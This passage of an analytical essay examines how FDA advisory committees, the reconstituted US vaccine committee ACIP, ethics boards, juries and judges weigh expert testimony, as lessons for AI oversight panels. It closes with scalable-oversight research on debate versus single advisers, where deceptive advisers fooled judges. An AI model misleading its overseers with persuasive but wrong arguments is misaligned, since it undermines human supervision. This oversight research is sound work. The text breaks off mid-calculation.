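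The two explanations could both be true, and the data cannot fully separate them because every committee switched at the same time and none kept the old rule for comparison. Urfalino and Costa describe another effect of voting aloud. A member who explained a vote while casting it could change how the next members understood the question, and by the end of the round they might not all have answered the same one. The FDA also mentioned this risk. *FDA Advisory Committees* (Zuckerman, 2006), a review of 11 drug and device committees between 1998 and 2005, describes members who wanted to reword the question so that they could vote yes in good conscience. Some of the old unanimity may have come from members agreeing to slightly different things.

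### The order of speaking

Simultaneous voting doesn't change the order in which members speak. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* analysed meetings of the FDA's panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005, and found that members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, whether the votes were simultaneous or sequential. In the sequential votes, members who voted later were also more likely to be in the minority, although herding should have pushed them towards the majority.

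This does not refute Newham and Midjord, because the study included only meetings where somebody dissented and so left out the unanimous votes, where herding would have been most complete. It does suggest that late speakers have a separate disadvantage. A longer study of device panels, *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making*, found that members of the minority tended to ask their questions later and that other members seemed less willing to take up their topics. Early speakers may decide what the meeting is about. If so, an objection can fail because of where the member who holds it sits, and a chair could reduce the problem by changing who starts each discussion.

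### Doctors, statisticians and everyone else

Most of the technical members on these committees are physicians, and a physician can know a disease thoroughly without being able to check a statistical analysis. Zuckerman quotes Steven Abramson, a doctor on the arthritis committee, who said of the statistics at a 1998 meeting on the drug Arava, "in my ignorance I can be very impressed with the data." Within a few years doctors had linked Arava to 130 severe liver reactions and 22 deaths. A statistician might not have foreseen them either, since rare side effects often appear only after a drug is in wide use.

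Research training did not make members stricter in Zuckerman's sample. On the drug committees, physicians and members with a doctorate but no medical degree each cast 73% of their votes for approval, while physicians who also had a research degree cast 80%. Zuckerman also found many members who criticised a study severely and then voted to approve the product anyway. These members understood the problems well enough to challenge the company but did not vote accordingly.

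On the device panels, Maisel-Campbell and colleagues found that biostatisticians spoke about 370 more words than physicians, in meetings where members spoke about 1,250 words on average. Biostatisticians made up 16% of the members on panels that voted unanimously, compared with 11% on divided panels. Statisticians may settle arguments about data that would otherwise split a panel. But the FDA decides how many to invite and may invite more for certain kinds of device, which could also explain the difference.

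Committee members who were neither physicians nor biostatisticians, such as engineers, epidemiologists, pharmacists and bioethicists, were the most likely to vote against approval. Their odds of voting no were about 2.4 times those of physicians, but they spoke less than physicians did.

*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) uses meeting transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to model how FDA committees learn from the answers to their questions. In its simulations, filling committees with government scientists or researchers from top institutions improved some committees' recommendations but not others'. Cutting the time for questions generally made recommendations much worse. In the model, questioning the company and the FDA's staff adds a lot to what members can learn from the documents alone.

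### Financial ties and expertise

In February 2005 a committee of 32 considered whether three painkillers, including Vioxx and Bextra, should be on the market. It voted narrowly in favour of those two. A study for The New York Times then found that ten of the members had financial ties to drug companies. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* reports that without those ten votes, the committee would have opposed two of the three drugs.

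Over many meetings, the link between company money and votes is weaker than the case suggests, and it depends on the kind of tie. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined 15,739 votes cast between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the company under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it as members with no ties. For a member otherwise equally likely to vote yes or no, that raises the chance of a yes from 50% to 60%. Members who sat on the company's advisory boards but not a competitor's had almost five times the odds, which raises that same chance to 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with none.

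AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* reports that Genevieve Kanter, who carried out the study, said at a conference that people should consider the kind of financial tie, neither dismissing ties in general nor being outraged by every one. The study cannot show that the tie caused the vote, because companies are likely to recruit advisers who already think well of their drugs.

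In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval when conflicts were defined narrowly, as the FDA does, but significantly less likely when the definition was broader. These results may be consistent with Kanter's, since a broad definition can include ties to competitors, which could weaken or reverse the effect of ties to the company itself.

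Committee members with financial ties to industry are often also the most knowledgeable. In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Camara and Kyle collected data on members' publications, research grants and industry payments, and found that members with industry ties published more and won more government grants. They estimate that these members were better at judging drugs and also more inclined to vote yes, but that removing the ties would change the chance of a yes vote only slightly.

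Congress tightened the conflict-of-interest rules for drug committees in 2007. Cooper and Golec found that the average expertise of committee members then fell sharply, and that members became more likely to vote for approval, the opposite of what the reform's supporters expected. Members' expertise also predicted their votes better than their financial ties did.

The conflict rules changed in the same year as the voting procedure, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the voting change. The Management Science study found that committees' advice improved after 2007 and attributes this to simultaneous voting. Cooper and Golec found that committees lost expertise at about the same time and attribute the loss to the conflict rules. Studies also disagree on whether committees became more favourable. The Management Science study found that they recommended a slightly larger share of drugs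 after the change, but in Newham and Midjord's data the average share of yes votes fell from 66% to 61%. The two studies used different sets of meetings and questions, which may explain some of the disagreement.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand's systematic review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence linking committee members' ties to their votes. The evidence is much clearer for members of the public who address the committees. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony compared with speakers without them. A committee that knows about a tie can discount the testimony, but hearing it still takes up meeting time.

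Many FDA advisers surveyed in *Conflicted Scientists* (McComas, 2005) were more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts of interest. Their view has some support in the voting studies, but they also had an interest in keeping conflict-of-interest rules loose, since strict ones might have excluded them.

### Consumer and patient representatives

By law, the drug committees include a consumer representative, who speaks for the general public. The FDA has also appointed patient representatives since 1991. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process*, based on interviews with 30 current and former committee members, says that some committees have no patient representative and that some representatives cannot vote.

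Newham and Midjord found that patient representatives were more likely than other members to vote yes and consumer representatives more likely to vote no. In their model, the average member had to be 58% sure that yes was the right answer before voting for it, compared with 67% for consumer representatives and 49% for patient representatives. The difference need not come from a misunderstanding of the science, since somebody with a serious illness may reasonably accept a treatment that a healthy person would consider too uncertain.

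Patient representatives were also the least likely to be herd types, at 32%, but that estimate has a wide margin of error and is not clearly lower than the 38% for regular members. Still, nothing suggests that patient representatives simply followed the specialists who voted before them.

In Zuckerman's earlier figures, consumer representatives voted for approval 75% of the time, almost exactly as often as physicians, which seems to contradict the finding about them. But Zuckerman had only 36 of their votes, all from before 2007, when members generally voted in turn. A regression in Newham and Midjord suggests that voting order matters. Consumer representatives were about 13 percentage points less likely to vote yes than comparable members when everyone voted simultaneously, but the gap was only about one point when members voted in turn.

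Consumer representatives may have held back their doubts when they had to vote aloud among specialists, and expressed them once everybody voted at the same time. The FDA may also have appointed more sceptical people after 2007. If the first explanation is right, the way a panel votes could hide a nontechnical member's willingness to challenge a company.

Some consumer representatives have technical training, so they are an imperfect example of nontechnical members. FDA guidance says that they should be able to analyse scientific data and criticise the design of a study, and several of those in Zuckerman's sample had nursing, public health or doctoral degrees. NCHR, a health research group that often criticises the FDA, told the agency that many consumer representatives lack these skills. They get more practice than patient representatives, though. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations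 among patient and consumer representatives* counted 39 consumer representatives and 98 patient representatives over ten years, with each group covering about the same number of meetings. That works out at an average of nearly six meetings per consumer representative and between two and three per patient representative.

Consumer and patient representatives often have conflicts of interest through organisations they are active in. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* found that at 38% of meetings, at least one of the two representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. Representatives often did not disclose these affiliations at the meeting. The section for them on the FDA's disclosure form is titled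 "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and does not mention organisations. Nobody has shown that these ties changed a vote.

### Why the votes cannot show who was right

These studies can all show who voted differently, but judging who voted better requires an independent way of knowing which drugs deserved approval, and the available substitutes all have faults.

One way to judge members' votes is to compare them with the FDA's own decisions. *FDA Advisory Committees*, a 2015 report by Golec and Cooper, found that members with conflicts of interest were around 40% less likely than others to disagree with the agency when it approved a drug. The report treats this as a sign that they may be good advisers, but the same result would appear if they and the FDA were both too lenient. The report also uses share prices, assuming that a vote that surprises investors is probably a mistake.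 But investors are trying to predict what the committee and the agency will do, and they can be right about that even when the drug is bad. The institute that published the report had a Pfizer lawyer on its board of overseers.

A drug's record after approval is better evidence. The Management Science study counted an error whenever a committee recommended a drug that later left the market over safety or effectiveness, or that later received a boxed warning. Such errors became less common after 2007. But this measure can't detect the rejection of a good drug, because if the FDA agrees with the committee, the drug never reaches the market and nobody learns what it would have done. A committee could therefore improve its score by rejecting more drugs, although the committees in this study did not do that.

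Newham and Midjord estimate how well informed members are partly from how often they vote with the majority. They find that consumer and patient representatives have less precise information than regular members, which is plausible. But a member who often dissented would look badly informed in such a model, whether that member was right or confused.

Canen and Iaryczower estimate that seven of the fifteen committees they studied reach the correct recommendation more than 80% of the time and that four do so less than half the time. Those four do very well at either approving good drugs or rejecting bad ones, and badly at the other. The difference comes almost entirely from how members weigh the two kinds of error rather than from the quality of their information. A committee that strongly fears approving a harmful drug will also reject some useful ones, even when its members understand the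 evidence well.

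## The US vaccine committee after its members were replaced

On June 9, 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines and when. Two days later he named eight replacements, some of them vaccine sceptics, according to CIDRAP's *RFK announces new ACIP members, including vaccine critics*. The FDA's committees never changed this abruptly, so ACIP looks like a better test of what a panel loses when its specialists leave. But its working methods and its members' views changed in the same months, which makes the effect of losing specialists hard to isolate.

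ACIP's advice has more legal force than an FDA committee's vote. Once the CDC's director adopts a recommendation, insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient, and the adoption also triggers some Medicaid and veterans' benefits. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) says that the committee has also had authority since 1993 to decide which vaccines a federal programme for children covers. In *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the government's lawyers argue that ACIP is mainly advisory because its recommendations don't trigger coverage until the director adopts them.

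### How Kennedy chose the new members

Joining ACIP used to take about two years. The CDC invited nominations from medical organisations, universities, and past and present members. Applicants sent a CV, letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms, which a steering committee reviewed. The charter calls for members who know immunisation practice, use vaccines in clinical work, do vaccine research or can assess how safe and effective vaccines are.

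The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged the new appointments in court. The federal judge, Murphy (2026), found in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the new process had taken less than four months, since Kennedy had only taken office in February. The health department had not published the usual call for nominations.

Kennedy appointed more members in September 2025 and in January and February 2026. Murphy found that only six of the 15 members sitting in March 2026 had any meaningful experience with vaccines, "even under the most generous reading". Those six include the two newest members, whom he did not examine but assumed were qualified, so only four of the 13 he did examine had such experience.

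Several of the other nine had long scientific careers in fields other than vaccines. Raymond Pollak, a transplant surgeon, had published more than 120 papers, and Catherine Stein, an epidemiologist who studies tuberculosis, had published 115. According to CDC's *ACIP Membership Roster*, Robert Malone had published more than 100. Murphy found no evidence of vaccine work by Pollak or Stein, and none by Malone since his early mRNA research in the 1980s and 1990s. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management, had two papers on vaccines, both posted online in 2025. Counting publications without checking their subjects would have made this look like a panel of experts.

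Judge Murphy may have been too strict in places. He included Kirk Milhoan, a paediatric cardiologist, among the six members he found to have no relevant expertise. But Milhoan has a doctorate on inflammation of the heart muscle, a rare side effect of the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Murphy worked mainly from short biographies on the committee's website because the government had offered little else, and he accepted that fuller evidence might show more experience.

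He did not assess the 17 dismissed members, so his ruling has no earlier figure to compare with six out of 15. The earlier figure was probably much higher, because those members were selected under rules that called for vaccine expertise, but this is an inference from the rules, not a count.

### Kennedy's reasons

Kennedy said he was removing the old members to restore public trust in vaccines, and accused them of conflicts of interest. Genevieve Kanter led a study of conflicts on the two main federal vaccine committees between 2000 and 2024. For ACIP, the study used the CDC's own disclosure records, according to CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*. RAPS's *Study disputes claims of rampant conflicts of interest* gives a recent rate of 6.2% for ACIP, or about one member in a full committee of 17. The most common kind of conflict was research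 funding. The study counted only the ties that members reported, but it does not support the claim that conflicts were widespread.

Some of the new members also had financial ties. BioSpace's *Experts Say Axed ACIP’s Conflicts of Interest Are ‘a Red Herring’* reports that Malone and Martin Kulldorff had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. Income from lawsuits against a company can bias a member against its products.

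There is less evidence about trust. Some states and professional societies have begun to issue their own vaccine recommendations, which suggests that many officials and doctors trust the committee less than they did. This evidence is limited because it does not measure public opinion and because some of the societies are suing Kennedy.

AJMC's *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees at Historic Lows* mentions another reason Kennedy gave for removing every member, which was that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028. An elected government may reasonably want its own appointees, but removing members with conflicts of interest would not have required a new majority. Wanting one suggests that Kennedy expected the new members to vote differently.

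### What happened to the usual method

ACIP's members used to vote on a question only after other people had worked on it for months. A working group that included CDC specialists and representatives of outside medical organisations studied the research and drafted a recommendation. CDC specialists then presented the evidence in public, and members assessed it using a formal evidence-to-recommendation framework. The framework covers a vaccine's benefits and harms, the importance of the health problem, people's values, cost, acceptability, fairness and feasibility.

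This method could lead the committee to recommend less vaccination. When ACIP considered extending the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that can cause cancer, to adults aged 27 to 45, the framework showed that the size of the problem in that age group was uncertain. The benefit varied from person to person, and routine vaccination would have been expensive. The committee therefore left the choice to patients and their doctors, a type of recommendation called shared clinical decision-making.

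Kennedy's department removed the outside medical organisations from the working groups in the summer of 2025, calling them "special interest groups". The committee then made some recommendations without convening a working group, according to Avalere Health's *How ACIP Policies, Processes Shape the US Vaccine Landscape*.

Fourteen former voting members of ACIP scored the committee with a standard tool for assessing national vaccine advisory groups. CIDRAP's *Quality of decisions made by CDC vaccine advisers has nose-dived* reports that the score fell from 100% in April 2025 to 58% in September. The former members had an obvious interest in the result, and the tool covers membership and independence as well as how the committee makes decisions. But some of their observations are specific enough for others to check. The committee posted its September agenda late and then changed it without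 notice. During a vote on a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, several members said they did not understand what they were voting on.

### The main votes

In June 2025 the new committee voted that manufacturers should stop using thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury, in flu vaccines. In September it voted 12–0 to make COVID-19 vaccination an individual decision instead of a routine recommendation, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy’s vaccine advisory panel upends shot recommendations* (2025). It also narrowly rejected a proposal to require a prescription for the COVID-19 vaccine, and recommended separate measles and chickenpox vaccines for children under four in place of the combined one. In December it voted 8–3 to stop routinely recommending hepatitis B vaccine for newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus, and to leave the decision to parents.

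For the hepatitis B vote, voting members, contractors and outside speakers led the presentations that CDC specialists would usually have given, according to Avalere Health's *December 2025 ACIP Insights and 2026 Emerging Priorities*. One speaker was Aaron Siri, a lawyer who brings vaccine injury cases and had been Kennedy's personal lawyer. The committee did not see the usual analysis of cost-effectiveness or of how doctors would carry out the change.

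The CDC adopted the committee's votes on thimerosal, COVID-19 and hepatitis B. The agreement between them means little here, because Kennedy had appointed the committee and headed the department that runs the CDC.

The health department made other large changes without asking the committee, so neither the specialists nor their replacements had a chance to object. In May 2025, 13 days before he dismissed the old members, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. In January 2026, with the new members in place, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11, citing practice in other countries.

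### The court ruling and its aftermath

On March 16, 2026, Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of the 13 members he had examined and every vote the new committee had taken. The 1972 law on advisory committees requires a balance of viewpoints that is fair for the committee's work. He concluded that the new ACIP probably broke this law, because people without vaccine expertise could not represent the range of views among vaccine experts. He did not decide whether any of the votes was scientifically wrong, or whether members and speakers had made misleading claims before each vote, as the plaintiffs alleged.

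The government had asked the judge to suspend only enough appointments to restore balance. He refused because he would then have been choosing the committee's members himself.

The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that at a hearing on October 6, the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain why the law allowed this remedy. By then ACIP had cancelled two meetings and had not met since the ruling. The government said it was reluctant to appoint new members whom the court might also block.

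The ruling stopped a committee that was probably unlawful, but it left the country without a working vaccine committee. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a medical conference that several questions had gone unanswered, including whether to give babies an early extra dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. In June 2026 the department issued a new charter that narrowed ACIP's role in recommending vaccines, according to Walensky. In November the department was still accepting nominations for new members.

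### Three changes at once

Expertise, prior views and staff support all changed between the old committee and the new one. Old and new versions of these three factors could combine in eight ways, and ACIP's history offers a reasonable look at only two. The most informative missing combination would be a committee whose members had little vaccine experience, were chosen without regard to their opinions, and worked with the old staff and working groups. The new panel's first meeting came closest to this in staff support. According to the minutes (CDC, 2025), a staff member presented a working group's review of COVID-19 vaccines, which had run from November 2024 to June 2025. But Kennedy had chosen the members two weeks earlier, and some were already known as critics of vaccines.

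Most of the committee's apparent failures have more than one explanation. The members who did not understand the vote on the combined vaccine may have lacked the necessary background. But the agenda had also changed, and no working group had prepared the question, which might have confused even a specialist.

Lack of expertise does not obviously explain the 12–0 vote on COVID-19 vaccines either. The twelve included Cody Meissner, a former head of paediatric infectious diseases at Tufts Medical Center who had served on both ACIP and the FDA's vaccine committee. In April 2025, the old committee had considered dropping the universal recommendation, so a panel of specialists might also have voted for a narrower recommendation.

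The proposal to require a prescription comes closer to testing the panel's knowledge. The former members argued that the panel did not understand how Americans get vaccinated, since 90% of adults who received a COVID-19 vaccine in 2024–25 got it at a pharmacy. Yet the panel had just gained a pharmacist, Hillary Blackburn, whose job was to improve access to medicines. The judge listed her among the members without vaccine expertise, but her training was relevant to this question, and the proposal failed.

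It is hard to tell how far the new members' decisions reflected prior views rather than ignorance. The members rejected the charge of bias. Medical Economics' *ACIP* (2025) reports that several told the September meeting they had recommended, given or received vaccines. The split votes also show that they did not act as a bloc. But mistakes that came from ignorance alone should sometimes favour vaccines and sometimes go against them, and the three votes that the medical groups challenged in court all put new limits on vaccines or weakened a recommendation. This is only weak evidence of bias, because the plaintiffs chose which votes to challenge.

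The case therefore cannot show how much losing expertise alone weakens a panel. It does show that an official required to appoint distinguished scientists can comply by appointing people distinguished in another field. A rule requiring "technical" members would allow the same thing unless it specified the work they must have done.

### Challenge and mere disagreement

The new ACIP did not defer to the CDC's specialists, and it changed several decisions. A panel can change decisions by voting against the experts' advice without finding anything wrong with their reasons. To challenge experts usefully, a panel has to identify a claim that may be mistaken and give the people who made it a chance to answer.

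Kulldorff opened the panel's first meeting by announcing one working group on the number of vaccines children receive and another to re-examine vaccines the committee had not reviewed recently. Both subjects are legitimate. Science News' *Vaccine policy in the U.S. is entering uncharted territory* reports that the members also reopened debates scientists had settled decades ago. Reopening such a debate is worthwhile if somebody has new data or found a flaw in the old studies. The former members complained that the panel instead concentrated on theoretical harms and relied on poor data.

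A panel needs to hear from people who disagree, so inviting a critic like Siri was reasonable in itself. The problem was that he spoke at a meeting where the CDC's specialists did not give their usual presentations. The September meeting was better in this respect. CBS News' *CDC advisory panel recommends keeping COVID-19 vaccine prescription-free* reports that outside experts argued with the members about their process and how to describe the vaccines' risks.

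The old committee's decision on HPV and the new committee's decision on hepatitis B both left a vaccine to individual choice. Critics of the HPV decision could look up the committee's conclusions about cost or benefit and dispute them. The new committee voted on hepatitis B without a cost-effectiveness analysis, so critics had no conclusions about cost-effectiveness to check.

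## Laypeople facing technical testimony: ethics committees, juries and judges

Several of ACIP's replacement members were accomplished scientists in other fields, and many consumer representatives at the FDA have some technical training. Research ethics committees, juries and judges provide better evidence about people without technical training. All three also have more power than an advisory committee. An ethics committee can refuse to let a study go ahead, a jury can find a company liable for an illness, and a judge can decide whether a merger breaks the law.

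### The lay seat on an ethics committee

In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) review research on people. Federal rules require each board to have at least one member whose main concerns are nonscientific and at least one with no other tie to the institution. Klitzman notes in *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012) that one person can fill both seats. Boards tend to call anyone in either seat a community member, though some are retired researchers or lawyers. In some surveys, the average board has 15 or more members, so lay members can be heavily outnumbered.

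The most direct evidence on what community members do on ethics committees comes from *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (Lidz, Simon and colleagues, 2012), based on recordings of 17 meetings at large medical research centres and interviews with 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Boards assign each application to one or more reviewers. Community members were rarely the lead reviewer and hesitated to take the role. As second or third reviewers, they participated less than other members in that position and were more likely to raise confidentiality. When the board had not assigned them the application, they played a markedly greater role and talked more than others about what the consent form disclosed.

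Ethics committee members who are not assigned to review a study usually say little. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) found that in meetings at eight leading US medical centres, chairs and lead reviewers contributed a lot and everyone else very little. *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009) reported early findings from the same research group that medically trained reviewers had a larger and more substantial role than community members. A board that seldom makes its lay members reviewers therefore keeps them out of most of the discussion, unless they interrupt.

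Lay members also narrow their own role. A lawyer on one board told the researchers that they could not "make reasonable sense out of the medical side of things", and instead tried to check whether the consent form described the study and its risks fairly. The survey *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* covered boards at the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. Nearly three quarters of the nonscientists who responded thought reviewing the consent document was their primary duty.

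Lay members of ethics committees do have an advantage in judging consent forms. A physician knows every word in a form and so may not notice that a volunteer would be confused. One chair told Klitzman that the board gave extra weight to community members' opinions and postponed applications with unclear consent forms. Lay members can therefore change a decision, although the evidence is a handful of such accounts and not a count of decisions.

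But a clear consent form can describe a badly designed study. On scientific questions, the lay members mostly rely on the doctors, who sometimes rely on earlier reviewers. A physician told Lidz and colleagues that when a study came from the NIH, reviewers largely accepted that "a lot of really good minds have already looked at this." The NIH's reviewers may well have been right, but a committee that takes their review on trust adds little to it.

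Some lay members stay quiet because they feel out of place. Klitzman cites a 2003 survey of 32 nonscientific or unaffiliated members, of whom 88% had occasionally felt intimidated or disrespected by the scientists on their board. Most of the 32 held advanced degrees. A trade-press article on the survey, *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*, describes a member with a research background whom the board classed as a nonscientist. He asked whether two patients had suffered adverse events because they had not taken a drug as instructed. By his account, the others looked at him as if he had "just landed from Krypton" and carried on. He knew enough to ask a useful technical question, but the board did not expect one from him.

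Lay members aren't always intimidated. According to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, the nonscientists on the NIH's own boards reported that they contributed actively and that colleagues listened to them. They averaged two per board (28 across 14 boards), and having an ally may have helped. Members at academic medical centres were more likely to report feeling ill prepared. Klitzman found that most community members received little or no orientation, and one interviewee recalled being told, "Just do what everyone else is doing."

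Britain's National Health Service gives lay members more seats on its ethics committees and a clearer route for their questions. *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* describes committees of up to 18 people, one third of them lay. Two members read the application closely and lead an initial discussion, the chair collects everyone's questions, and the researcher then comes in to answer them before the committee decides. A question is harder to ignore when the chair puts it to the researcher than when a lay member raises it during a conversation between doctors.

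### Jurors and impressive credentials

A juror has to judge the science, whereas a lay member of an ethics committee can leave it to colleagues and concentrate on the consent form. In a lawsuit over a toxic chemical, the verdict may depend entirely on the scientific question.

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested what jurors do when they struggle to follow an expert. They showed 54 adults from the Princeton area an hour-long video of a mock trial in which a worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. His employer admitted the exposure, so the jurors had to decide only whether PCBs had caused the illness. The only evidence came from one scientist on each side.

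The researchers varied the credentials and language of the worker's scientist. In some versions he had degrees from prestigious universities, 45 published articles on cancer and the editorship of a journal. In others his degrees came from obscure colleges and he had published much less. He either said plainly that PCBs caused liver disease in rats, mice and monkeys, or testified in jargon, with terms such as "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology checked that the plain and complex testimony conveyed the same information. The employer's scientist was eminent and hard to follow in every version.

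The percentages and group sizes in the paper imply these verdicts:

| Worker's scientist | Testimony | Jurors who sided with the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent | Complex | 11 of 12 | 96% |
| Modest record | Complex | 10 of 16 | 49% |
| Eminent | Plain | 9 of 14 | 53% |
| Modest record | Plain | 10 of 12 | 70% |

When the testimony was complex, jurors believed the eminent scientist much more than the one with the modest record, although both made the same argument. When the testimony was plain, the eminent scientist did slightly worse, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

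This was a single experiment with only 12 to 16 people in each condition. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for the difference in verdicts under complex testimony, but Fisher's exact test on 11 of 12 against 10 of 16 gives about 0.18. The jurors' probability estimates and confidence ratings show the same pattern more strongly than the verdicts do.

The comparison between the first and third rows is more worrying for an oversight panel, because the eminent scientist was far more convincing when he was harder to understand. The researchers had not predicted this and could only guess at the reason. Perhaps jurors who already trusted the scientist's record took the jargon as further proof that he knew his subject. A developer's chief scientist might likewise be more convincing when the panel can't follow the briefing.

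Jurors in all four groups scored about the same on a true-or-false test of the evidence, averaging 7.3 out of 10, where guessing would give 5. So the jurors who relied on credentials remembered roughly as much as those who did not, which suggests that remembering what an expert said is a poor sign that a juror weighed it.

Unlike real trials, this experiment had no cross-examination or discussion among the jurors. Cooper and colleagues thought discussion might help jurors realise that a CV had swayed them, or might lead them all to follow one member who claimed to know the subject. Jurors relied on credentials even though the employer's scientist contradicted the worker's. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that in the wider research, cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see flaws in a study. NSF, the US science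 agency that funded further research led by Cooper, reports that jurors' views of an expert also depend on whether the expert is paid, and that the effect is again larger when testimony is complex.

Jury selection makes the problem worse. In long civil trials, jurors are less likely than usual to have a college education or knowledge of the subject, partly because lawyers use their right to reject jurors to remove people who know something about it. Those who appoint an AI panel can instead choose people who know the subject.

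### What a short economics course did for judges

Judges have more time and much more practice than jurors, but few were trained in the subjects on which experts testify. In American antitrust cases, which concern mergers, price-fixing and monopolies, they often have to choose between economists with conflicting statistical models. When an American Bar Association task force surveyed 42 antitrust economists, only 24% thought that judges usually understood the economics in a case.

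Many federal judges have taken a two-and-a-half-week course in basic economics at George Mason University's Law and Economics Center, taught by economists including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. One instructor described the content as "pretty much straight economics", such as how competitive markets work and how to calculate what a future payment is worth today. *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (Baye and Wright, 2011) used this course to estimate how a known amount of training affects a nonspecialist.

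One study covered 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006. It counted a case as complex if the judge's opinion contained any of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "economic expert", and as simple otherwise. One side or the other appealed about half of the decisions in the 222 complex cases, compared with 26% in the 492 simple ones.

Parties appealed 22.7% of the 97 decisions written by judges who had already taken the course, compared with 35.5% of decisions by other judges. The benefit seemed limited to simple cases. After Baye and Wright adjusted for year, case type, plaintiff type and court circuit, training was associated with an appeal rate about 11 percentage points lower in simple cases, but no lower in complex ones.

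Their explanation is that a basic course teaches a judge how competition affects prices, which is enough for a simple dispute, but not how to find the fault in an econometric model. This is plausible, and it fits a view the paper quotes from Richard Posner, a judge and authority on antitrust, that the average judge or juror cannot be expected to understand every criticism of an econometric study.

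But the data for complex cases are too limited to show that training didn't help there. The estimate was an 8.8-point rise in appeals, and its test statistic implies a 95% range of very roughly a 15-point fall to a 32-point rise. That range includes the 11-point fall estimated for simple cases. Trained judges decided only two of the 78 merger cases, the most complex kind in the sample. The result for simple cases is also fairly weak, because it is significant only at the 10% level with the full set of adjustments.

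An appeal is an imperfect sign of a mistake, because a company will appeal even a sound decision if enough money is at stake, and complex cases may involve more money. In defense of the measure, Baye and Wright argue that the losing side has usually paid its own economists, so it is well placed to know whether the judge got the economics wrong, and that it would not pay for an appeal without some hope of winning. Reversals by a higher court would be a better measure if there were more of them. Higher courts overturned about 3 of the 22 appealed decisions by trained judges and 52 of the 219 by the others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

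The judges also volunteered for the course, so they may already have been more interested in economics or better at judging. Baye and Wright adjusted for postgraduate degrees and the party of the president who appointed each judge, and the estimates barely changed, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out other differences. Wright worked at the university that ran the course. Critics have called such courses junkets that teach judges a conservative, free-market kind of economics. The lower appeal rate does not rebut that criticism, because a course might make judges both more competent and more sympathetic to one side. An AI oversight panel taught by a developer's staff would face the same suspicion.

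Experience did not appear to substitute for the course, since judges who had written more antitrust opinions did not have noticeably fewer appeals. However, most judges had written few or none, which makes an effect hard to detect. A technical background does not guarantee better decisions either. Baye and Wright cite a 2001 study of patent cases in which judges with technical backgrounds on the specialist appeals court had about the same reversal rates as those without. Training in one field may be little help in another, such as a chemistry degree in a software patent case.

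Judges can appoint an independent expert, but none did so in the 714 cases, so each had to decide which side's economist to believe.

### Setting one expert against another

An opposing expert might let a panel catch errors that its members could not find themselves. AI safety researchers have tested this idea because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two well-informed speakers argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which the judge hears a single adviser argue for one answer that may be wrong. A panel that hears only from the developer is in much the same position as that judge.

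*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) asked human judges to answer questions about a text they could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time when two people with access to the text debated the answer, compared with 74% when they heard from only one. With AI models in place of the people arguing, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, so adding an opponent made no detectable difference. The researchers attributed this partly to their models being much worse than people at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer. AI systems in 2026 argue far better, so the results with AI models are a poor guide to them.

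Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time. If half the advisers were in that position, the judges' accuracy with truthful advisers, *a*, follows from the overall figure:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × *a* = 74%, so *a* = 88%

People judging a debate were wrong 16% of the time. Compared with a single adviser, then, the opponent cut the share of false answers that judges accepted from 40% to 16%, but raised the share of true answers that they rejected from about 12% to 16%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the adviser is wrong. On these figures a single adviser would produce more correct decisions overall if the adviser argued for the truth more than about 86% of the time:

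60% + 28% × (share of truthful advisers) = 84%

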